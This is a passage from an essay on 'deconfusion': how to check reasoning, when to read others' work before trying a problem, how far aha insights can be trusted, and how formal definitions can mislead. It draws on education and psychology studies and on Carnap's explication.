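The main weakness of reasoning from first principles is that errors accumulate. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With twenty steps, it is about 36 per cent, so a person can find every step convincing even though at least one is probably wrong.

Steps that depend on the same concept tend to be right or wrong together. If each is still 95 per cent reliable, all ten are more likely to hold than if their errors were independent. But a confused person may be relying on a bad concept throughout, and then each step is far less reliable than that. Rereading the argument won't help much, because they will be using the same concept to check it.

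He can effectively shorten the chain by testing a result in the middle. If the conclusion of the fifth step matches something he knows on other grounds, only the remaining five steps are in doubt, and the chance that they all hold is about 77 per cent.

Extreme cases are useful for checking a result because the right answers are often obvious. Shannon works out a formula for the capacity of a channel with three symbols, in which noise never affects the first but sometimes changes the second into the third or the third into the second. If noise never swaps the second and third, the formula gives log₂ 3 bits, as it should for three usable symbols. If noise swaps them half the time, nobody can tell them apart, and the formula gives 1 bit, as it should for two usable symbols. Checking these two cases would expose many mistakes, though it doesn't prove that the formula is right in between.

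Another check is to reach the same conclusion by a different route. Shannon used three methods to estimate the redundancy of English, and all of them gave about 50 per cent. One calculates it from the statistics of letters and words, another deletes letters from a text and asks someone to restore them, and the third uses results from cryptography. A mistake in the letter statistics wouldn't affect how well a person restores the deleted letters.

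Demski describes a similar kind of backup for plans. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair of assumptions. If only one assumption fails, one argument still works. If each assumption independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, there is about a 90 per cent chance that both assumptions behind a given argument are true, but about a 99 per cent chance that this holds for at least one of the three arguments. Demski warns that people can make a plan look safer than it is by counting arguments they don't find conclusive.

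A simple check, changing the unit of measurement, also reveals a problem in Shannon's own theory. For quantities that vary continuously, such as lengths, he replaced the sum in his formula with an integral, without deriving the new version from his three requirements. Suppose a rod is equally likely to have any length up to one metre. The new formula gives 0 bits in metres, about 6.6 in centimetres and about −10 in kilometres, though our uncertainty about the length is the same. His results about channels still hold, because they depend on the difference between two such values, which cancels the effect of the unit. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later went back to the original formula for separate options and worked out what happens as the options are divided more and more finely, to get a measure that doesn't depend on the unit.

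## Should you study others' answers first or try the problem yourself?

Researchers give different advice on whether someone who has just found a confusion should first think it through or read what others have written. Reasoning from first principles can compound one's own errors, but relying on others' answers can mean adopting their mistakes.

Turner once recommended thinking first, though by 2024 he no longer worked this way. He would think about a problem alone, ignoring existing work as far as he could, until he knew what was confusing about it and what a solution would look like. He believed this kept him from anchoring on other people's ideas. When he wondered whether "responsibility for outcomes" has a simple core, he decided almost at once that it doesn't, without looking at the philosophical papers on it, and he called this the right move. It may have been, but he couldn't know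 what those papers contained. He meant the advice for young fields such as AI alignment and for questions where the difficulty is finding the right formalism, and he didn't expect it to work in physics or abstract algebra.

In *Exercises in Comprehensive Information Gathering* (2020), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, recommends surveying a whole body of facts. To find out what economists' "capital goods" are, he sorted about 7,000 American companies by their non-financial assets. The top 100 owned about half the total, so he went through their annual reports and looked up whatever he didn't recognize, such as the "central offices" that made up $90 billion of AT&T's assets. He also spent about a week of evenings reading every title in five years of the journal *Nature*, along with any abstract that looked interesting. He thinks such surveys reveal gaps in people's knowledge that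 they weren't aware of, and that a first look at a new field teaches more than an eighth course in a familiar one.

Turner and Wentworth both rely on their own experience, and they disagree less than they seem to. Turner avoids other people's theories, whereas Wentworth mostly collects facts and learns what people are working on. Someone could do both, for example by learning where all the telephone exchanges are while still thinking for himself about what capital is. A broad survey should also help with borrowing ideas, because a problem can remind you of queueing theory only if you have heard of it.

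### Trying before the lesson

*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment that compared the two orders. Manu Kapur ran it with 133 fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds in Singapore who had not studied standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a set of numbers varies. Some classes first spent 40 minutes trying to invent a formula to show which of three football strikers was the most consistent, using each striker's goals for 20 seasons. Then the teacher compared their solutions and explained the standard one. In the other classes, the same teacher explained the standard formula first and the pupils solved the striker problem afterwards.

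Kapur chose the numbers so that all three strikers average 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19. A pupil who subtracts the worst season from the best gets 10 for every striker. If she adds up how far each season is above or below the average, she gets 0 each time, because the pluses and minuses cancel. The standard deviation avoids this by squaring the differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. It gives about 2.6, 2.4 and 3.4, so the second striker is the most consistent. A pupil who has already watched the pluses and minuses cancel can see why the differences are squared.

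The groups that tried first produced six solutions on average, but none found a formula that worked. The next day, these pupils did better than the others on questions about why the formula has its form and on a related topic they hadn't been taught, and about equally well on calculation. Those who had produced more solutions also learned more, though this may be because abler pupils do better at both. Kapur compared whole classes instead of assigning pupils at random, and only the pupils who tried first heard the teacher discuss their solutions before explaining the standard formula. Some of the benefit may have come from that discussion.

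In 2021 Kapur and Tanmay Sinha combined 166 such comparisons, with more than 12,000 participants. Trying first improved understanding and transfer to new problems by 0.36 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), so the average student who tried first did better than about 64 per cent of those who had the lesson first. The effect reached 0.58 when teachers followed Kapur's design closely. The two groups hardly differed in calculation skills. Kapur invented the method, and about three quarters of the comparisons were in mathematics or physics, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

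Trying first didn't help everyone. Children in roughly the second to fifth years of school learned slightly more when the lesson came first, and so did students learning general skills such as designing a fair experiment. Sinha and Kapur suggest that the problems used to teach general skills may not show students that they are failing. In the striker problem, by contrast, students can easily see that a formula is no use if it gives all three men the same score. Confused people often lack such a signal, so it is worth looking for cases that a concept sorts wrongly.

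According to *Rethinking pre-training* (2025), recalling prior knowledge helps students only if that knowledge is relevant to the task. The research review in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) concludes that a tutor's explanation works best after a student gets stuck, but that confusion becomes harmful when it lasts long enough to turn into frustration or boredom.

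In *Struggle First, Prompt Later*, Akgun and Toker (2025) studied the same choice when the explanation comes from a chatbot. In their first experiment, 61 university students learned a simple statistical test and then faced a cybersecurity problem that needed a more advanced one. About half were randomly assigned to attempt the problem before they could use ChatGPT, and the rest could use it immediately. The two later experiments compared different kinds of preliminary question, so they don't directly test whether students should try first. From all three experiments, Akgun and Toker conclude that preliminary questions from an AI system improve learning, most of all in open-ended tasks where students have to weigh options. They also describe earlier work in which people who tried to answer a question before searching the web remembered more, especially if they already knew something about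 the subject.

### Why a clear explanation may not be enough

Derek Muller's physics videos show what an explanation has to do for someone with a faulty concept. Once a ball thrown upwards leaves the hand, gravity is the only force on it apart from air resistance. Many students think the ball also carries an upward force from the hand, which fades until gravity overcomes it. They are confusing force with velocity.

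In *Saying the wrong thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned first-year physics students to watch one of four videos on Newton's first two laws. All four contained the same correct physics. The students answered the same 26 questions before and after watching.

| Video | Length (minutes) | Average gain in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, concise lecture | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| The same lecture with interesting extras | 11:22 | 2.41 |
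| The same lecture, stating and refuting common mistakes | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| A student with those mistakes talking to a tutor | 11:22 | 4.77 |

The extended lecture was as long as the conversation, so extra time can't explain the difference. The results cover only 364 of the 678 participants. Muller and colleagues excluded the rest, including people who hadn't finished, had watched several videos or had rushed the tests. Among the most advanced students, the differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but including the mistakes didn't seem to hold them back.

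THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015) reports that some students told Muller they hadn't needed to pay much attention to the clear lecture because they already knew how such things worked. The lecture had made them more confident in their wrong theories.

Every student attempted the questions before watching, so this wasn't a test of trying first. But even after trying the problems, students gained little from the clear lecture, probably because they couldn't tell from it where they had gone wrong. Sinha and Kapur likewise found that trying first helped more when the teaching built on the students' own solutions. Someone reading alone has no tutor to do this, but can write down an answer before opening the book, then look for sentences that contradict it.

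### When an example gets in the way

The case against reading first comes mainly from research on design. For *Design fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith asked final-year students and practising mechanical engineers to design things such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind cooks and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some also received a drawing of a possible solution, supposedly to show the format their answers should take.

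Crilly (2019) explains in *Creativity and fixation in the real world* that the drawings contained deliberate faults, some of which contradicted the instructions. Designers who had seen a drawing tended to repeat its main features, even when the experimenters told them to avoid particular ones. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. Warning readers to be critical may therefore not protect them from an idea they have already seen.

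Crilly also collects examples from outside the laboratory. One engineer blamed the example of steam turbines for delaying a solution in gas turbine design by almost a decade, though Crilly cautions that this is only an anecdote and that nobody knows what evidence supports it. In another case, the industrial designer Kenneth Grange was working on a train whose carriages would stay permanently coupled. The engineers had kept the buffers, which this train would never need, because they were used to designing locomotives that also had to shunt carriages. Grange wanted a more streamlined shape, and his questions led the engineers to realize that they could leave the buffers off.

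Thinking alone isn't a complete protection either, since designers can become just as attached to their own early ideas.

### When nobody has the answer

Kapur and Roll stress that the method works when instruction follows. If Kapur's lesson had ended after 40 minutes, each group of pupils would have left with six bad formulas they had made up. So these experiments support trying a problem before reading the answer, but not instead of reading it. Someone confused about infinity is in much the same position as the pupils, because he can read Cantor's answer afterwards. The results probably apply to him quite well, although the pupils struggled for less than an hour and he might be tempted to go on for months.

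When nobody has an answer, researchers need another source of correction, such as an experiment or a colleague who looks for counterexamples. Without correction, they are like the students learning general skills, who had no way to tell that they were failing.

The design experiments are more like research in that a bicycle rack has no single correct design. But Jansson and Smith gave people one flawed example, whereas a researcher can usually read several competing accounts that have survived some criticism, and each may help the researcher see what is wrong with the others.

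Both kinds of experiment are a reason to make a short attempt first and write it down. This takes an afternoon at most and gives the reader something to compare with others' answers. He then has to choose between reading those answers and continuing alone.

### A rule for choosing

Three things seem to matter most: how mature the relevant field is, how much harm a wrong framework would do, and whether one could check a borrowed answer. A field is mature if people who disagree about much else still use its main concepts in the same way and get results with them. We can combine the three in a rough formula. Read next if

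*pS* > *R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*

Here *p* is the chance that somebody has a sound answer, which is higher in a mature field, and *S* is the hours that answer would save. *R* is the hours it takes to find and read the work. *L* is the hours that adopting a wrong framework would waste, and *c* is the chance of catching its faults by checking. The formula assumes that if there is no sound answer, there is a tempting wrong one. Nobody has tested the formula and its inputs are guesses, but it shows which guesses matter.

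Suppose a school nurse says that a screening test is reliable because it detects nine out of ten infected pupils, and later says that it is unreliable because most pupils who test positive are healthy. Medical statistics is a mature field, so she might put *p*, the probability that its answer is right, at 0.95. Suppose also that a right answer would save her 20 hours, that finding it would take 2 hours, and that she would catch 90 per cent of wrong frameworks before they wasted 40 hours. On average, reading would save her 0.95 × 20 = 19 hours and take 2 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 40 = 2.2 hours, so she should study others' answers first.

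She would learn that "reliable" can mean either sensitivity or positive predictive value, and she could check the difference by counting. If 10 pupils in 1,000 are infected, the test detects 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 9 per cent of the 990 healthy pupils, that adds about 89 false positives. Only 9 of the 98 positive results are then correct, so both of her remarks were true.

No account of what it means for a system to reason about the real world has won general agreement, so a researcher might put *p* at 0.1. Suppose a sound answer would save her 500 hours, the reading would take 40, and a wrong framework would waste 300. If she had only a 20 per cent chance of noticing that a framework was wrong, reading would save her 50 hours on average but take up 256, so she should keep thinking. If she could catch 95 per cent of wrong frameworks, reading would take up only about 54 hours on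 average, and the choice would be close. She should still read other people's accounts once she has her own, because they may contain cases that show hers is wrong. She can collect facts about how different programs work at any time without adopting anyone's theory.

Many questions have a part that others have solved and a part that they haven't, so studying others' answers and trying the problem yourself have to alternate. For example, a headteacher says that her school is improving because its average exam score has risen from 60 to 65. But pupils who were strong when they arrived still average 80, and the others still average 50. The average rose only because the strong pupils used to make up a third of the year group and now make up half. She sometimes uses "improving" to mean better results and sometimes to mean better teaching.

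She might start on her own by comparing only pupils who had similar scores on arrival. Next she should read some statistics, because it is a mature subject and she can check its advice against her old records. She would learn that if individual scores typically vary by 15 points, the average for a group of 25 will be off by about 3 points through luck, so she can conclude very little from a rise of 2 points. Then she has to think for herself again, because no statistician can tell her whether a school with better attendance and the same exam scores has improved. If she decides that it has, she will need to read more, since a mild winter with little flu could raise attendance as much as anything her teachers do.

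## How can you tell that a confusion has gone?

When the headteacher separates the two things she had meant by "improving", she will probably feel finished. But Yudkowsky writes in *Dissolving the Question* that people who have really finished know it, "but unfortunately the reverse implication does not hold". So a person who still feels that something is unanswered, or that someone has fast-talked him, should keep working. A person who feels finished may be right, or he may just be enjoying having refuted somebody else's mistake. Yudkowsky compares this to sleep, because people who are awake know they are awake, but dreamers don't know they are dreaming. He guesses that at least a fifth of a skilled reasoner's effectiveness comes from not stopping too early.

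Yudkowsky may trust dissatisfaction too much. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show that it isn't there, then lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because it wins whenever the first choice was wrong. Plenty of people follow this argument, confirm it with playing cards and still feel that two closed doors must mean even odds. Yudkowsky could reply that they haven't worked out how their minds produce that feeling. But a traveller who understands mirages still sees a lake in the desert, and he isn't confused as long as he doesn't walk towards it. It seems reasonable to treat dissatisfaction as a reason to look again, and to stop after several more tries if one finds neither a question nor a case one gets wrong.

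### How often sudden insights are right

Psychologists have studied a feeling similar to the one Yudkowsky describes, the "aha" that comes with a sudden solution. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) describes four experiments with different kinds of puzzle. In one kind, people saw the words "crab", "pine" and "sauce" and had to find a word that makes a compound with each ("apple"). They had 15 or 16 seconds, and after each answer they reported whether it had come suddenly or they had worked it out deliberately.

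Otto's Drexel University press release, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, reports that 94 per cent of the sudden answers to word puzzles were correct, compared with 78 per cent of the deliberate ones. In puzzles where people had to recognize an object in a scrambled picture, the figures were 78 and 42 per cent.

The time limit probably explains some of the difference. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people who run out of time while reasoning may guess, whereas an insight arrives complete or not at all. In the word puzzles, 34 per cent of the answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of the earlier ones. Someone who spends several weeks trying to clarify a concept has no such deadline, so the gap in accuracy between their deliberate conclusions and their insights may be smaller.

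The share of insights that are correct also varies with the puzzle. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from more than 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle. In two of them, about 63 per cent of insights were correct, compared with 38 and 34 per cent of deliberate answers. In the third, 38 per cent of insights were correct, compared with 19 per cent of deliberate answers, so someone who trusted every insight would still have been wrong most of the time.

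It is also unclear what causes the feeling. A person who thinks of "apple" can check it against "crab", "pine" and "sauce" almost instantly, and the successful check may produce the aha. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* found that insight went with correct answers across several types of problem, but its results could not show whether the feeling merely accompanies correct solutions or reflects a way of thinking that is better at finding them. If the feeling comes from a quick check, it is only as reliable as that check, and there may be no quick check for a concept such as "fair" or "goal".

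### When no answer key exists

Newer research suggests that the feeling of insight is a much weaker guide on problems without a single correct answer. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Each evening for two weeks, they could describe their most creative idea of the day, say whether it had felt like an aha, and rate its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

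| Ideas | Average rating that evening | Average rating after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' aha ideas lost value, although they still ended slightly ahead of the writers' other ideas. McGuinness and colleagues think this is because physicists tend to work on problems with one right answer and writers don't. But the writers were also about fifteen years older on average, and nobody besides the participants judged the ideas.

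A second study avoided both problems by having the same 100 people solve word puzzles like "crab, pine, sauce" and think of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer, people rated the strength of their insight from 0 to 10, and two judges scored the creativity of the uses. The strength of the insight accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the puzzles, but only 3 per cent of the variation in the judges' scores.

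People's creativity ratings of their own uses rose much more with insight than the judges' ratings did. Each extra point of insight went with a rise of 0.27 in a person's own five-point rating of an idea, but only 0.08 in the judges' score. So a person would rate an idea that came with an insight of 8 about 1.6 points higher than one that came with an insight of 2, while the judges would rate it about half a point higher.

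Nobody can look up the answer when coming up with a new account of fairness or a new use for a brick. Unlike a use for a brick, though, an account of fairness can contradict itself or misclassify a clear case, and a person can check for these errors.

### An insight about something else

The feeling can also come from the wrong source. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an aha about one thing makes another thing seem true. According to McGuinness and colleagues, people judged whether statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals" were true. In some statements, they first had to unscramble a key word, such as "iliuthm".

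In *The dark side of Eureka*, a preregistered study with 300 participants, Laukkonen and colleagues found that people gave statements higher truth ratings after solving an anagram of a word in them, such as "lithium" in a statement about metals. Solving the anagram is no evidence that the statement is true. People who can unscramble "lithium" may know more chemistry, but that wouldn't explain why ratings of false statements rose too. The effect was larger, at 0.63 standard deviations, when people had felt an aha.

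*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) extended this to beliefs that are hard to prove either way, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". In experiments with 3,000 participants, including a direct replication, people again rated the statements as truer when they solved an anagram and had an aha. In another experiment, with 1,564 people, this happened only if the aha and the statement came together.

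Essays that aim to remove a confusion often contain clever examples, and each can give the reader a small aha that makes the main claim more convincing. The reader could guard against this by writing down the claim without the examples and rereading it the next day. The experiments don't show whether the extra conviction would have faded by then, but the examples would no longer be adding to it.

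Psychologists can even induce false insights. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, they first got people thinking about a theme, then gave them anagrams that looked like words related to it but had other solutions. People often had an aha moment for the wrong word. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, but someone who has had one big insight about a concept has little to compare it with.

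### Why clarity is tempting

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor sign of a good scientific explanation. He attributes much of this sense to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, people's tendency to think they could have predicted something once they know it happened. For Trout, an explanation is good because it is accurate about the world, regardless of how anyone feels about it. A medieval astronomer could follow every step of Ptolemy's system and feel that he understood the heavens, even though the system wrongly put the earth at the center.

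If the headteacher thinks she now understands what makes results rise and fall, she can guard against hindsight bias by writing down her prediction of next year's results before she sees them. An explanation that she can only produce afterwards may be no better than the students' "heat conduction".

C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people can't investigate everything, so they need some way to decide when to stop, and they often stop when things seem clear. Anyone who knows this can manipulate them by making things seem clear when they don't understand them. A conspiracy theorist can blame a bank failure, an epidemic and a lost election on the same secret group, which gives his followers a ready explanation for anything that puzzles them. Nguyen also worries about institutions that reduce complicated things to a number. If a university ranks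 applicants by their average grade, it can quickly compare a violinist with a chemist, and the staff may stop wondering what the grades leave out.

Nguyen compares clarity to sugar, which people like for reasons that made sense when it was scarce. He recommends becoming suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept. That ease is a reason to check an idea but not to reject it, since Cantor's pairing test is easy to accept and also sound. Deconfusion needs the same check, because an essay that promises to leave no question behind offers readers the feeling that makes them stop inquiring.

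### Tests that don't depend on the feeling

Suppose the secretary of a chess club keeps contradicting himself about how many active members it has, because he sometimes means people who have paid and sometimes people who turn up. He wants the number to set out enough boards on Thursdays, so he decides to count as active anyone who came to at least one of the last four meetings. He could test this definition in several ways.

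One test is for the secretary to try his account on new cases that he didn't use to build it, such as a man who always comes but never pays, or a woman who plays only in away matches. Random cases are a weak test. If a faulty account gives the right verdict nine times out of ten, it will pass a test of ten random cases about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The secretary will learn more from cases where his account and a rival one give different verdicts. He also needs to know which verdicts are right. He can find this out by seeing who comes on Thursday, but a researcher studying goal-directedness may have only the intuitions that were confused in the first place. She can start with those she would be most reluctant to give up.

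Independent people should also reach the same verdicts. Suppose two club officers separately go through a list of 100 members, each marks 90 as active, and they agree about 86. That sounds impressive, but if they had marked 90 names at random they would have agreed about roughly 82. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

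The agreement between the officers, corrected for chance, is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. So the definition leaves them a lot of room to disagree.

However, high agreement doesn't prove that a definition is right. If the secretary defined active members as those whose surnames begin with A to M, the officers would agree perfectly. People can also agree without having any definition. The two judges in the brick experiment agreed fairly well about creativity (0.74 on a similar scale), but this doesn't mean either could have explained what creativity is.

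The most direct test is whether the application gets easier. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap similarly counted fruitfulness among the marks of a good replacement for a vague concept. The secretary can count the missing and unused boards for ten weeks and compare them with the ten weeks before, though the comparison might mislead him if the summer holidays started in between. False ideas can also be useful, as when belief in an angry spirit kept the hunter away from the leopard. And a researcher whose application is decades away can't wait for the result. Shimi's own account of deconfusion had not yet passed this test when he proposed it.

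Finally, the secretary could try to write his idea as a program. Someone on LessWrong credits Yudkowsky with asking whether you understand a concept well enough to write a program that has it. Programming works for much the same reason that explaining how a device works reduces the illusion of explanatory depth, which is that a person has to supply every step. The secretary would have to decide how to handle cancelled meetings and people who joined last week. If he can't program, he could write instructions for a clerk who has never seen the club.

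But a program can run without containing the idea. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that those parts understood something. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead, just as Yudkowsky bans suspect words, and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood anything.

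### What Faraday and Maxwell show

Programs are one kind of formalization, and Nate Soares thinks formalization allowed whole fields to grow from the intuitions of people like Faraday and Archimedes. He cites Maxwell's equations, the slow acceptance of complex numbers, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy's nineteenth-century overhaul of real analysis, the theory behind calculus.

These examples are stronger evidence about spreading ideas than about having them. Soares says that researchers such as Faraday had mostly correct intuitions long before anyone formalized them, so Maxwell had something good to formalize. A person who suspects he is confused can't assume the same about his own intuitions. Soares also picks cases that turned out well, so they don't show how often an exact theory led people in the wrong direction.

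In 1934, the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard suggested another use for formalization. He thought the main obstacle to discovering new kinds of geometry was that Euclid's fitted everyday experience so well that it seemed to be the nature of space. When mathematicians treated "point" and "line" as symbols governed by rules, they could change a rule and see what followed, without their picture of a straight line getting in the way. One LessWrong reader objected that Euclid had already formalized geometry, and that the new geometries took about another two thousand years. Evidently, writing down the rules was not enough without someone willing to change them.

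### Two traps

Shimi, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science, thinks people with backgrounds like his are too eager to formalize. He knows that a researcher whose argument fails when a colleague asks what a word means can miss the certainty of proofs and turn to equations.

Shimi calls the first danger obsessive formalization. The researcher quickly invents a mathematical definition and enjoys proving things about its properties, but forgets to check whether the definition fits the idea he cared about. Shimi admits he did this himself with goal-directedness, as John Wentworth pointed out to him.

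A precise definition can capture the wrong idea. Suppose some parents complain that classes are crowded at a school with 60 pupils, in classes of 10, 10 and 40. Someone proposes to measure crowding by the average class size, which is 20. The school can afford one more teacher, so it could split the class of 40 into two of 20, or a class of 10 into two of 5. Either way, the average falls to 15. By this measure the plans are equally good, although the first helps 40 pupils and the second leaves those pupils in a class of 40.

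The parents had been thinking about how many children are in the room with their own child. To measure that, we have to average over pupils instead of classes, so that a class of 40 counts 40 times:

(10 × 10 + 10 × 10 + 40 × 40)/60 = 30

Splitting the large class reduces this figure to about 16.7, while splitting a small one reduces it only to about 29.2. The average class size had seemed clear. Any two clerks would have calculated the same number, and a programmer could have written the calculation in one line.

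To avoid this, Shimi advises distrusting the certainty that a neat definition produces. He recommends imagining that the definition has already failed and looking for where it failed. For example, he searched for cases where his own definition of goal-directedness could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. He also suggests building several models that contradict one another, which makes it obvious that none can be accepted without more thought. Another option is to stay informal for a while and collect examples that do and don't fit the concept. Shimi learned this from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who deliberately keeps his ideas vague until they settle into their final form.

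The other trap is to judge a definition by the standards of mathematics, where people admire work that is sophisticated, elegant or very general. In Shimi's experience, most deconfusion needs only basic tools such as graphs and probability distributions, and he would choose an accurate definition over an elegant one. The definition also doesn't have to cover every conceivable case, so the parents don't need a theory of crowding that works for a school with infinitely many classes. Shimi thinks these standards do most harm to newcomers, who conclude that they must learn a lot of advanced mathematics before they can contribute. He gives philosophers and most social scientists the opposite advice, to try building more models, because they are already suspicious enough of formulas.

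### Is an early formalism worth having?

Turner also warned against formalizing too early, which he thought only turns confusion into mathematics and may lead people to mistake the symbols for progress. He wanted to reach a state of mind in which the right equation is obvious. Unlike Shimi, he expected the mathematics to be as elegant as the insight behind it. Judging by elegance would have misled the parents, because average class size has the simpler formula.

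A reader on LessWrong defended early formalization in an exchange with Shimi. The reader argued that someone who thinks he has clarified a concept but can't formalize it should suspect that he is still confused. The reader accepted that some formalisms come too soon or are unnecessary, but said that researchers who are making progress will also produce many that look premature or useless, because they write them to test how well they understand something.

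The parents' mistake supports this. They could have complained about crowding for years without noticing that the word had two meanings. Once someone wrote down the wrong formula, they could discover the problem by considering just two possible uses for a new teacher.

Cauchy's work on calculus, which Soares cites as a success, includes a similar mistake. In 1821 Cauchy stated that if an endless sum of continuous functions (roughly, those whose graphs have no jumps) adds up to a definite value everywhere, then the total is continuous too. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception:

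sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − …

Historians still argue about exactly what Cauchy meant, but his theorem was definite enough for Abel to find a counterexample. Each term in Abel's series is a smooth wave, but the sum climbs in a straight line to a certain point, then jumps down and starts again. Mathematicians later worked out that they had been using "converges" for two different conditions. The theorem is true under the stronger one, uniform convergence.

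Shimi agreed with the reader that it should be possible to write a completely clarified concept as a program. He only denied that a concept has to reach that stage to be useful. For example, alignment researchers have learned a lot from the idea of convergent subgoals without a formal account that covers all of them. He also thought that even formal work got its value from moving back and forth between the mathematics and informal intuitions.

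The dispute is smaller than it seemed, because much depends on how long someone keeps a formalism that isn't working. The average class size took a minute to write down and was worth having even though it was wrong. A researcher who had spent two years proving theorems about it would have found it much harder to give up.

He might also have been right to keep it for another purpose. Wentworth advises formalizing a concept for one application first, then for others, and then trying to unify the results. He generally doesn't expect to clarify a concept with fewer than three applications. A teacher who wants to know how much marking to expect needs the average class size, 20. A parent needs the average over pupils, 30. A fire officer checking whether everyone can get out of a room needs the size of the largest class, 40. In this case there may be nothing to unify, and the school would do better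 to publish all three numbers and stop using the word "crowded".

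## How does deconfusion differ from what philosophers already do?

A school that replaces the word "crowded" with three exact figures is doing what Rudolf Carnap called explication. Carnap set out the method in a 1950 book on probability, and philosophers who write about it still mostly start from his account. Part of what Shimi and Soares describe was therefore familiar to philosophers long before anyone called it deconfusion. Ludwig Wittgenstein's way of making philosophical problems disappear and a more recent movement called conceptual engineering also closely resemble deconfusion.

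### Replacing "warm" with temperature

Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, Carnap set four requirements for the replacement. One of his own examples was to replace "warm", which depends on how things feel, with temperature:

- Similarity: people should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Soup that feels warmer than milk nearly always has a higher temperature. But on a frosty morning an iron railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, because iron draws heat out of the hand faster.
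- Exactness: the new concept needs explicit rules of use. With a good thermometer, anyone can find out which of two baths has the higher temperature, even if they differ by a tenth of a degree.
- Fruitfulness: it should help people to state general laws. If a sealed bottle of air warms from 7 °C to 35 °C, its absolute temperature rises from 280 to 308 kelvins, so its pressure rises by a tenth. Nobody could state such a law about air that feels chilly and air that feels hot.
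- Simplicity: the definition and the laws should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

These requirements are rather vague. Carnap didn't say which kinds of similarity matter or how to count general laws. One law about gases could become 365 laws if it were restated for each day of the year. He did point out that an explication can't be correct in the sense of matching the old concept exactly, because the old concept was inexact.

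Scientists do this all the time. Brun (2016) mentions mineralogists, who explicate hardness by testing which minerals scratch which.

In 1960 W. V. O. Quine gave the method a more practical form, using the ordered pair as his example. Row 2, seat 5 in a cinema is a different place from row 5, seat 2. But mathematicians who want to build everything out of sets have a problem here, because a set has no order, and {2, 5} is the same set as {5, 2}. What they need from an ordered pair is that (*x*, *y*) = (*z*, *w*) only if *x* = *z* and *y* = *w*. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition does the job:

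(*x*, *y*) = {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}

The first seat becomes the set {{2}, {2, 5}} and the other becomes a different set, {{5}, {2, 5}}. Nobody has to believe that a cinema seat really is a set of sets. Quine's advice was to work out what purposes a troublesome expression serves and then find a less troublesome way to serve them. Sixty years later, Shimi says much the same about choosing an application. Carnap also came to a similar view when, in a later reply to a critic, he made exactness relative to a task or goal (De Benedetto 2023).

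Pluto shows how explication differs from dissolving a question. Astronomers had discovered several objects like Pluto, including the more massive Eris, but had no agreed definition for deciding whether these were planets. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet must orbit the Sun, be heavy enough for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. This explication gave textbook editors a count of eight planets, but many people still felt that Pluto is really a planet. Yudkowsky's account of the leftover question explains that feeling, but editors couldn't use it to decide how many planets to list.

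### Wittgenstein and the boiled egg

Wittgenstein thought that philosophical problems arise when people misuse language, typically by carrying the rules for a word from one use to another. Someone who sees clearly how people use the word should find that the problem has disappeared and needs no solution.

Wittgenstein discussed St Augustine's puzzle about how people can measure time. The past has gone, the future hasn't arrived and the present has no length, so there seems to be nothing to measure. Wittgenstein thought Augustine had in mind measuring a length, where the whole thing is there at once. People use "measure" differently when they talk about time. A cook looks at the clock when she puts an egg in the water and again when she takes it out four minutes later, and she never needs all four minutes in front of her at once. Once Augustine notices this, he has no reason to think that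 the cook is doing something impossible.

This closely resembles dissolving a question, and Yudkowsky would presumably accept the diagnosis. But Wittgenstein wanted philosophers to describe how people use words, without offering explanations or hypotheses. He would have thought that a sketch of a network in the brain belonged to another subject. Yudkowsky, however, warns in *Dissolving the Question* that "proving that you are confused may not make you feel any less confused", and he keeps going until he can explain how the mind made the mistake.

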